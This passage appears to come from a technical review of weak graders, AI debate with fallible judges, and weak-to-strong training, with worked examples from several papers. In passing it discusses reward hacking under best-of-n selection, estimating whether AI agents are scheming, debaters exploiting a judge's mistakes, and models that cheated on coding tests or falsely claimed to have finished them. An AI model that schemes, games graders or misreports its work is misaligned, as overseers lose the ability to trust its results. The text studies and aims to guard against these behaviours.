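With a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on the loss is 0.20 for the best of 16 and 0.50 for the best of 100. A larger set of candidates is also more likely to include a very good answer, so quality can rise at first and then fall as candidates are added. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows at about this rate in some cases, and they warn that the best number of candidates may be impossible to know in advance, especially for individual prompts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which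 increasing selection must eventually reduce quality.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that limits how strongly selection can favour rare outputs with high scores. The company would set this limit separately from the number of candidates, so drawing more candidates can't push quality below a guaranteed level. But the best limit depends on the size of the grader's error, which the company would need strong labels to estimate.

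Training a model on the grader's scores can increase an output's probability by far more than a factor of 16, so the company needs a new audit of the trained model's outputs.

### When no stronger evaluator exists

Every bound so far requires strong labels. For some questions, such as whether a new AI safety method would work, the best available judge may be a person who makes systematic mistakes. Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute addressed this problem in a 2025 post on debate.

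In debate, one AI system argues that a claim is true, and another tries to refute it. They break the claim into smaller questions until they reach ones a human judge can answer. Asking the judge the same question repeatedly can remove random errors, but if the judge is consistently wrong about a question, the AI arguing for a false claim can win by relying on the judge's wrong answer.

Instead of assuming that the judge is reliable, Irving assumes only that it is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which. He also lets Bob choose any set of questions that makes up at most $\varepsilon$ of the total and overwrite the judge's answers to them.

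This rule protects against false claims because Bob can choose exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and replace those answers with the right ones. Alice then loses, as she would have with a perfect judge. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so he can defeat a true claim that depends on a single judgment. Alice therefore needs an argument with enough independent support to hold up whichever answers Bob is allowed to overwrite. With unlimited computing power on both sides, she wins exactly when such an argument exists. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic limits on the debaters.

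A list of every question that Bob rejects would be too long to write down, so the post suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff each time keeps his answers consistent, and testing him on random questions shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to plan his whole strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

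### A fraction of which questions?

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on whether one counts the questions people ordinarily receive or the ones trained debaters put to the judge. Irving points out that these may be very different. A judge that is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong every time if the debaters learn to ask strange questions that all fall within that 1%. Best-of-16 can multiply the share of errors by at most 16, but nothing comparable limits how far trained debaters can move away from ordinary questions.

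Counting the debaters' own questions avoids this mismatch, and researchers can collect these questions by running the trained debaters. But people have little experience with such questions, so it is harder to justify assuming that the judge is nearly always right. The questions may also change whenever the debaters receive more training.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no ground truth to check the judge's answers against. The reply offers two partial solutions. On some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and comparing them with the ordinary judge's answers helps estimate $\varepsilon$ if the distribution of questions is known. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$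 until debate stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The reply concedes that this sets $\varepsilon$ by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

Dai's objection seems largely right. Comparing the judge with a larger team is an audit against a better reference evaluator, so it works only where one exists. It also misses any mistake the team shares with the judge. Raising $\varepsilon$ as far as possible makes debate more robust, but doesn't show that the chosen value exceeds the judge's real error rate.

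Another commenter under the post questions whether Alice could win at all. The commenter imagines a debate about one computer program, with a judge who can tell whether any program will eventually stop. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer. This assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the claim, which fits the version with Cliff because it begins with the claim. Counting only questions that arise in debates about that claim would make this harder for Bob, but the judge would then have to be reliable on those questions.

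### Combining judgments that share an error

Even when individual judgments are sound, developers can combine them badly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in plans to have AI agents do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. Developers would need to combine many results into an overall estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal.

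Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the initial probability of scheming is 50%, and each paper's test always gives a reassuring result for a safe agent and does so half the time for a scheming one. Ten independent reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and all ten tests would then be reassuring for any agent, the same results reduce the probability only to about 9%, which is more than 90 times higher.

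The shared error may also come from the agents that did the research, if they have the same training, or from human reviewers with the same blind spots. Basing the estimate on a few key papers would make it easier to see what they have in common, but if an agent chooses the papers, the estimate depends on the agent's judgment. Bowkis and colleagues say debate and similar methods don't yet solve the problem, because these methods have no good way to combine uncertain judgments whose errors are related. They suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts use networks of probabilities to map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a map can't include a shared assumption that nobody has noticed.

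Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' mistakes to be unusually hard to catch. If training rewards research that reviewers approve of, it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Best-of-$n$ has a similar effect, with the weak grader's score in place of human approval. They support this claim mainly by argument. They cite tests in which current models cheated on impossible coding tasks or falsely claimed to have finished them, but those tests don't measure how often expert reviewers would miss such mistakes in real research. Irving also worries about human judges in this setting, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

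## Training a stronger model on the weak grader's labels

Besides computing a score from its 10,000 weak labels, the company could use them to train a larger model as a better grader, or to teach a new model which answers people prefer. The larger model may correct some of the weak grader's mistakes and copy others, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which.

### The procedure

Burns and colleagues study weak-to-strong supervision in four steps:

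1. Train a small model, the teacher, on cases with true labels.
2. Have the teacher label new cases.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find the accuracy it could have reached. This is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

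If the teacher is right on 60% of test cases, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and a worse one has a negative PGR.

PGR compares each student with its own ceiling, so a higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures for two newer models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42. PGR is also unreliable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the teacher is at 78% and the ceiling at 80%, a test on 1,000 cases gives each accuracy a standard error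 of about 1.3 points, more than half the gap.

A company with enough true labels for step 4 would have little reason to train on weak labels. Researchers therefore run the comparison on tasks where true labels are plentiful and hope the results carry over to tasks where such labels are scarce.

### What the students recovered

Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

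| Task | What the model predicts | PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Falls |
| Chat reward modelling | Which of two responses people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stays low |

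Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, even though training rewarded them only for matching the teacher. But the result was weakest on reward modelling, the task most like learning from a grader's verdicts. If the teacher scored 60% and the student could reach 70% when trained on correct labels, a PGR of 0.1 would mean the student recovered a tenth of that gap and scored 61%. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

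These figures come from ordinary training on the teacher's labels. The next section describes a change to the training objective that greatly raised PGR on the language tasks.

### How much of the teacher's error the student copies

Comparing the student's answers with the teacher's one by one shows more than PGR does. Suppose the teacher and student from the first example give the same answer on 76 of 100 two-option questions.

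| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Student wrong | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The student copied 22 of the teacher's 40 mistakes, corrected 18 and added 6 of its own. Even without true labels for each question, the agreement rate would be enough to detect some copying. The teacher is right on only 60 questions, so at least 16 of the two models' 76 matching answers must be shared mistakes.

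Burns and colleagues found this pattern on all three kinds of task. Agreement between student and teacher was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose early in training and then fell well before it had seen all of the data once, apparently because it learned the task first and the teacher's errors later.

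### Errors made to order

To find out which mistakes students copy, Burns and colleagues constructed teachers whose mistakes they controlled. They took a mid-sized model's internal representation of SciQ, a set of science questions, as a long list of numerical features for each question. The student was a simple linear classifier that could use all of the features. They compared three kinds of teacher:

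- A linear classifier restricted to the first few features. The student could reproduce its verdicts exactly by ignoring the remaining features.
- The true labels with random ones flipped, until they were only as accurate as the restricted classifier. Nothing about a question predicted whether its label was wrong.
- A restricted classifier with random flips added to its verdicts.

The restricted teachers learned from 10,000 questions, and the students learned from labels on another 13,000. Students trained on the restricted classifier's labels hardly improved on it and copied many of its mistakes. Students trained on randomly flipped labels became much more accurate than those labels. The student trained on the mixture removed the added noise but learned the restricted classifier's systematic verdicts, including the wrong ones, and ended up close to that classifier's accuracy.

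In a further test, which used ordinary training on several datasets, Burns and colleagues flipped just enough true labels to match a weak model's error rate. They flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these sets, though all had the same share of wrong labels. Students learned the errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

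This is the distinction between uniform and case-dependent label noise from the discussion of larger training sets, now measured on students. A student can therefore be both more accurate and more biased than its teacher. In the running example, the weak grader passed 750 of the 1,000 bad answers whose mistakes it shared, but only 150 of the other 2,000. Suppose a student can tell these groups apart and learns the more common verdict for each kind of answer. It will pass all 1,000 answers with a shared mistake, fail the other 2,000 and pass all 7,000 good ones. Its error rate is 10%, down from the grader's 12.5%, but its judge bias is +10 points, up from +5.5. If the ceiling is 95%, PGR is 0.33, which indicates an improvement even though the overall pass rate is further from the true rate than before.

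### Why a student can beat its teacher

Averaging over many labels is one explanation for how a student removes random mistakes, and Burns and colleagues suggest another for pretrained students. A large language model may already distinguish correct science answers from incorrect ones, so the labels only have to indicate that the trainer wants this distinction. Labels that are right 60% of the time may be enough for that.

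Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove in simple mathematical models that a student can do better than its teacher in three ways. First, a student with a stronger penalty on complicated fits can smooth out quirks that the teacher picked up by fitting its own training data too closely. Second, the student's penalty can match the structure of the task better than the teacher's does. Third, the student can learn the easy parts of a task from the teacher and rely on its own pretraining for harder parts that the teacher can't capture.

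### The disagreement theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that under certain conditions the student improves by at least the amount by which it disagrees with its teacher. The theorem is about numerical scores. Let $f$ be the true score, $g$ the teacher's and $h$ the student's, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of scores. Then

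$$d(h,f)\le d(g,f)-d(h,g).$$

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student disagrees with it by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. A student that reproduces every label has zero disagreement, so the theorem guarantees no gain, and the student's error is the same as the teacher's, 0.20.

The theorem requires the student to belong to a convex class of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. The class is convex when training adjusts only the last layer of a network, because a weighted average of two linear functions is also linear. The student must also be the function in the class that best fits the teacher's labels, and the class must contain the function that gives the correct labels.

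The proof is geometric. One can treat $f$, $g$ and $h$ as points in space, with $d$ as squared distance:

1. The student $h$ is the point in the class closest to the teacher $g$.
2. The truth $f$ is also in the class, so by convexity every point on the line from $h$ to $f$ is too.
3. Moving a small step from $h$ towards $f$ can't bring the student closer to $g$, because $h$ is already the closest point. In symbols, the average of $(f-h)(h-g)$ can't be negative.
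4. Expanding the teacher's squared error gives
$$d(g,f)=d(h,f)+d(h,g)+2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-h)(h-g)].$$
The last term is at least zero, and dropping it gives the theorem.

This is Pythagoras's theorem for a triangle whose angle at $h$ is at least 90 degrees.

Suppose, for example, that half of all answers are long and half are short, and both groups have a true average quality of 0.70. The teacher gives long answers 0.90 and short ones 0.60, so its mean squared error is (0.20² + 0.10²)/2, or 0.025. The student can't take length into account, so it must give both groups the same score, and the best fit to the teacher's scores is 0.75. Its mean squared disagreement with the teacher is 0.15², or 0.0225. Its own error is 0.05², or 0.0025, which equals the teacher's error minus that disagreement. Training has removed the length bias because the student couldn't represent it, but the student has still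 learned the teacher's average leniency of 0.05, which it could represent.

### When the truth lies outside the class

Now suppose that the long answers are better, with true scores of 0.90 and 0.60. The teacher's scores are all correct, but the same student still gives everything 0.75. Its disagreement with the teacher is again 0.0225, but now all of that is error that the student has introduced. The company couldn't tell the two cases apart without strong labels, because the weak labels, the student and the disagreement are the same in both.

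If the best function in the class has an error of $\varepsilon$, Charikar and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the last term of the proof gives a more concrete limit:

$$d(h,f)\le d(g,f)-d(h,g)+2\sqrt{\varepsilon\, d(h,g)}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the limit on the student's error rises from 0.15 to 0.195, almost the teacher's 0.20. The guaranteed gain disappears once $\varepsilon$ reaches a quarter of the disagreement, here 0.0125, so the student class has to come much closer to the truth than the student comes to its teacher. The version for limited data adds a term that shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, this term is 0.1 times a constant, which could be larger than the gain.

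Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated tasks, where the gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement. When they swapped the two models, so that the better one taught the worse one, the disagreement instead matched the accuracy lost. The same thing happened when they pretrained both networks on too little data, because the eight-layer student then learned a worse representation than its two-layer teacher.

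Charikar and colleagues' results on real molecules fit their theory less well. In one test, a large pretrained model was trained separately on labels from each of eight smaller teachers to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The theory predicts that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two, but the student's error was higher than that in all eight cases. With the largest teacher, for example, it was 1.07 instead of at most 0.90. Either the truth lay outside the class of functions the student could learn or there were too few labels. Charikar and colleagues suggest deploying the student for which teacher error minus disagreement is smallest, and this did pick the best of the eight. But so would picking the student with the largest teacher, and calculating the teacher's error requires strong labels.

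Convexity is also a strong requirement, since training all of a network's layers doesn't satisfy it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification. It relaxes convexity by letting the student be a weighted average of several strong models, but this adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity requirement but requires the student to be close to an average over possible teachers.

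None of these results shows that disagreement with the teacher is good in itself. A student that disagrees because its training went wrong is not the best fit to the teacher's labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Bounds on accuracy and calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, drop the convexity requirement for classification and get a weaker result that works in both directions. They measure error and disagreement with KL divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities and is zero when they match. If $D$ is the disagreement between teacher and student, then

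$$\text{teacher error}-C\sqrt{D}\;\le\;\text{student error}\;\le\;\text{teacher error}+C\sqrt{D},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. A student that closely imitates its teacher can be neither much better nor much worse. Training reduces $D$, so it also reduces the room for improvement. For a larger $D$, the bounds allow a gain but don't promise one. Yao and colleagues also prove a version of the disagreement theorem for KL divergence, which does promise a gain, but it again requires a convex class that contains the truth.

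They derive similar limits for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. For two-option questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy can differ between student and teacher by at most

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}.$$

With $D$ = 0.05 this limit is 0.22, so a teacher with a gap of 0.05 could have a student with a gap anywhere from 0 to 0.27. The limit is informative only when imitation is nearly perfect, as at $D$ = 0.0001, where it is 0.01. A company that uses selective grading should therefore set new confidence thresholds for the student instead of keeping the teacher's.

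Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the less harmful of two responses, using 4,000 weakly labelled pairs. With longer training, the students' accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the teacher's. GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than its much smaller teacher, which scored 90.95%.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a simplified image classifier. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long can undo some of the improvement. Burns and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy in large students.

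### Which errors survive in theory

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the student's error into parts when both models are linear and learn from one example at a time. One part comes from the student's imperfect training, and more weak labels can reduce it towards zero. Another comes from noise in the teacher's training. The student inherits this noise in full for the patterns it has learned, but strongly dampens it elsewhere. The last part comes from what Wu and colleagues call the teacher's blind spots, and it remains even with unlimited data.

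Suppose an answer's true quality is $x_1+0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ is clarity and $x_2$ is factual accuracy. The two are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The teacher can't detect factual accuracy, so its labels depend only on $x_1$. A student that can measure both gives $x_2$ no weight, because $x_2$ doesn't help predict the labels. Measured against true quality, the student's average squared error is 0.5², or 0.25, however many weak labels it is trained on. The same student trained on true labels could reach zero error.

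Wu and colleagues also prove that, with enough weak labels, a student will outperform its teacher, and that PGR approaches 1 as the teacher's own training set grows. Both results assume that neither model has blind spots on the task, so they cover the teacher's noise but not the systematic error that makes a weak grader hard to use.

In Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism, the student learns features that its teacher can't capture, which seems to contradict the blind-spot result. The results differ because the student analysed by Wu and colleagues starts from zero and learns everything about the task from the labels, while Moniri and Hassani's can draw on broader pretraining. A real language model is more like Moniri and Hassani's student. But pretraining helps only if it connects the missing feature to the task, and a company would have to test whether it does so for a particular blind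 spot.

Other theoretical work also suggests that a student can overcome noise in its teacher's labels, but gives less support for overcoming the teacher's missing ability. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) attributes the student's gain to reduced noise where its features differ from the teacher's, which fits the finding from Goel and colleagues that students gain more from less similar teachers. It covers only tasks that both models have the capacity to learn, so it leaves open the case where the teacher's limited ability is the main problem. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks that differ only in width. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. They find smaller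 gains or none for other targets and lengths of training.

### Weak labels for human preferences

The low PGR for reward modelling suggests that weak teachers are poor guides to human preferences, but Tao and Li (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. For training, they kept about 100,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless response in each pair. They trained OPT-125M, a tiny model by current standards, on the human labels for one part of the data and then used it to label the rest. They trained one copy of each student on these weak labels and another on the original human labels for the same pairs. A separate large reward model, which they call the gold reward model, scored the students' responses to new prompts.

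| Student | Gold reward, weak labels | Gold reward, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

The weak labels gave slightly better results every time, and did so again for all four OPT students on a summarisation task. When GPT-4 compared the two copies' responses to 100 prompts, each copy won about half the time. The teacher's size also made little difference. OPT-1.3B scored 4.84 with labels from OPT-125M, 4.78 with those from a teacher ten times as large, 4.91 with those from Llama-3-8B, and 4.52 with those from GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on this dataset.

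OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs. Tao and Li argue that many of the disagreements were human mistakes, because the gold reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of them. It scored the human choice higher in the other 55.7%, so by this measure the human labels were right about 4.5 percentage points more often over the whole dataset. It is unclear why the students trained on OPT-125M's labels still did slightly better than those trained on the human labels.

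OPT-125M and the human disagreed mostly on close calls. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times which response in each pair was better and recorded how often it gave its more common answer. The average was 84% on pairs where OPT-125M and the human agreed and 66% where they disagreed. Random answers would average about 62%. Mistakes on such pairs do little harm, because neither response is much worse than the other. The teacher may also have smoothed out differences between individual crowd workers by learning from thousands of their choices.

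But one of Tao and Li's own tests suggests that the gold reward is a crude measure of label quality. They trained OPT-1.3B only on pairs where the weak label contradicted the human one, and its gold reward still rose by 1.79, more than two-thirds of the 2.61 gained from the full set of weak labels. Before learning from the preferences, each student had learned to imitate the responses its teacher chose. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to write like an assistant, which even the responses that humans rejected can teach.

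This also helps reconcile Tao and Li's results with those of Burns and colleagues, who measured how accurately a student predicts human preferences. Tao and Li measured the quality of what the student writes, which can improve without the student becoming a much better judge of responses. Writing quality may matter more to a company that wants a helpful chat model, and by that measure the weak labels look good enough. The low PGR is more relevant to a company that wants a better grader. The gold reward model and GPT-4 may also share preferences with the weak teacher that people don't have, so blind human comparisons of the students' responses would be stronger evidence than either model's judgments.

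### Do small models err like the evaluators they represent?

When a company trains a stronger model on its own weak grader's labels, that grader's mistakes are the ones that matter, and the company can measure them with an audit. How closely a small model's mistakes resemble those of human supervisors becomes important when researchers use the model to represent them.

Burns and colleagues think future models may copy human mistakes more readily than today's models copy the mistakes of small models. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are likely to become very good at predicting what a person would say. They have had much less practice at predicting a small model's verdicts. To test the effect of easy imitation, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's verdict to every question. The student could then copy the teacher without working out how it made its decisions,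 and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. This is an extreme case, since in practice the student isn't given the teacher's verdict, but it shows that the gains on the language tasks depended on the teacher's errors being hard to imitate.

Pretraining may also make today's results look too good. The students had probably read discussions of similar science questions by people who knew the answers, and no such discussions will exist for questions beyond human ability. The image experiment with AlexNet partly addresses this concern, because its students saw no category labels in pretraining and still recovered about half of the gap.

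Human errors may also depend more on difficulty. A person checking advanced work might be reliable on the easy parts but unable to judge the rest. Burns and colleagues tested a simplified version of this by training models on true labels for easy cases only. On chess puzzles, where the difficulty ratings came from human players, these models did well on the full test set. On the hardest puzzles, they were no better than models without that training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full test set. Correct supervision on easy cases is therefore sometimes enough, but the chess result suggests it may not be when the hard cases require something new.

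The preference data allows one direct comparison between a small model and people. OPT-125M disagreed with the crowd workers mainly on pairs that GPT-4 also had trouble separating, so its errors were at least concentrated on difficult cases. That doesn't show that people make the same mistakes on those pairs, and crowd workers choosing between chat responses are not experts judging work beyond their expertise. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct check, such as having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those from small teacher models.

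## Reducing the errors that the stronger model inherits

Ordinary training rewards the student for matching every label from the weaker teacher, including the wrong ones. To inherit fewer errors, the student has to depart from some of those labels, which requires evidence about which ones are wrong. That evidence can come from the student's own predictions, the teacher's low confidence in a label, or an estimate of how often the teacher errs on each kind of case.

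### Trusting the student's confident answer

Burns and colleagues changed the training objective so that the student also learns from its own answers. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that answer $x$ is good and $f_w(x)$ the teacher's. Let $\hat f_t(x)$ be the student's answer as a plain verdict, 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary confidence loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big),$$

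where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. This is the same as training the student towards the mixture $(1-\alpha)f_w(x)+\alpha\hat f_t(x)$.

Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 0.70 chance of being good and the student gives it 0.20, which counts as a verdict of 0. With $\alpha$ = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.70, or 0.175. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 0.70, but this target keeps it at about 0.20. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns the task from the teacher before its own answers start to count.

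Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the answers in each batch count as good, which suits their balanced datasets. In the running example, 70% of model A's answers are good, so this rule would push about a fifth of all its answers from good towards bad. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the share of good answers from the weak labels. The audit sample gives a better estimate here, because the weak grader passes 75.5% of A's answers and using its labels would build its judge bias into the student.

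In the 2023 experiments, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher trained the largest student. Students agreed less with their teachers, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and often helped little when teacher and student were close in size. Its benefit also depends on the teacher's errors being hard to copy. In the test that added the teacher's verdict to every question, average PGR with the confidence loss was only 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

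EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. It set aside four of the 25 datasets, on which every model was almost perfect. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the other 21. If it made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur only about 1% of the time. But EleutherAI's own tests, which account for the size of each improvement or decline, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The results suggest that the confidence loss usually helps a little but sometimes does a larger amount of harm.

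EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly these model sizes, so its replication neither contradicts nor confirms the large gain for the largest student. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also found that the confidence loss helped only slightly when students from the small GPT-2 series learned to choose harmless responses.

### Trusting the teacher where it seems reliable

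Another approach is to keep only the weak labels that are likely to be right. Burns and colleagues tried training on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The harm from training on fewer and easier examples may outweigh the benefit of cleaner labels.

A gentler version keeps every label but gives the unsure ones less influence. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* does this by swapping the roles of teacher and student in the cross-entropy. For a two-option question the penalty becomes

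$$-f\ln f_w-(1-f)\ln(1-f_w).$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the student's prediction $f$ is $-\ln\big(f_w/(1-f_w)\big)$, where $f_w$ is the teacher's prediction, so a more confident teacher influences the student more. The slope has a magnitude of 2.94 when the teacher's prediction is 0.95, but only 0.20 when it is 0.55. Students trained with this loss consistently did better than those trained with the ordinary loss. However, a confident teacher influences the student just as strongly when it is wrong as when it is right.

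In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) look for a better sign of reliability in the teacher's activations. They train a small network on questions with known answers to predict from those activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. The network then scores the teacher's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The network was trained on a different set, MMLU.

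| How the training examples were chosen | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Teacher most confident | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Two teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels, same number of examples | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The filtered weak labels did as well as true labels in five of the eight teacher-student combinations, significantly better in one and significantly worse in two. Filtering by the teacher's own confidence worked much less well for the OLMo student and no better than random selection for the Qwen student.

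These results also show that PGR can overstate how much a method helps. The OLMo teacher scored 43.1%, so the student trained on random weak labels has a PGR of 0.83. But the student already scored 73.8% before training, and the weak labels added only 0.9 points, whereas true labels would have added 7.4. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the untrained student's score, which puts the gain at 12% of what true labels would have achieved. A company should do the same whenever its student outperforms its teacher before training.

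The filter added less on competition maths, where students learned by reinforcement learning. Randomly chosen labels from a teacher that solved about 4% of the test problems raised Qwen3-8B's score from 18.9% to 26.0%. Filtered labels raised it only slightly further, to 26.6%, and true labels raised it to 27.4%.

Trust functions need access to the teacher's activations and true labels for similar questions. The questions can come from a different dataset, but the filter became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Filters also cannot correct labels, so if the weak grader errs mostly on long answers, a good filter removes many of those answers and the student has to generalize to them from short ones.

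One can also check whether a label fits the student's representation of the data. EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the student's activations to predict the weak labels, then dropped the 10% of examples where the classifier disagreed most with the label. This did worse than ordinary training, as did replacing the weak labels with the classifier's predictions. Such a filter is better suited to removing random errors than systematic ones, because a classifier can learn to predict systematic errors. If the grader nearly always passes long answers, for example, the classifier can learn that too, and the wrong labels on long answers will seem to fit.

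### Stopping early and moving in small steps

Large students often learn the task first and the teacher's errors later, so stopping training early can help. Burns and colleagues found that stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked. They call using true labels this way cheating, because their setup assumes that nobody has them for the task. But a company with an audit sample has some, and could use 250 of its 500 strong labels to choose when to stop and the other 250 to measure the result.

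On chat reward modelling, stopping this way added about five points. Burns and colleagues also trained students to generate the responses in the preference data before training them on the preferences. Together, the two changes raised PGR close to its level on the language and chess tasks.

Another option is to train a series of increasingly large students, each on labels from the one before. Adding two intermediate models between teacher and student improved PGR on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. The same approach helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered the labels at each step of a chain and report that the gains accumulated. EleutherAI relabelled the data with the student and trained a fresh copy of the same size, but found no consistent improvement over two rounds.

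### Estimating the teacher's error rates

A noise model keeps every case but replaces its weak label with a probability. It starts from the strong model's own view of an answer and adjusts that view according to how much the weak verdict should count. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a version with five steps:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model for its verdict on each case with several prompts and in both answer orders. The average gives a prior probability.
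2. Record features of each case, such as the teacher's confidence and how much the strong model's verdict varies between prompts.
3. Estimate how the teacher's sensitivity and specificity change with these features.
4. Combine the prior with the weak verdict by Bayes' rule to get a new probability, the posterior.
5. Train the student on the posteriors, then repeat the estimates with the student's predictions. Wen and colleagues do this twice.

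If the prior is $\pi$ and the weak grader passes the answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p\,\pi}{p\,\pi+(1-q)(1-\pi)}.$$

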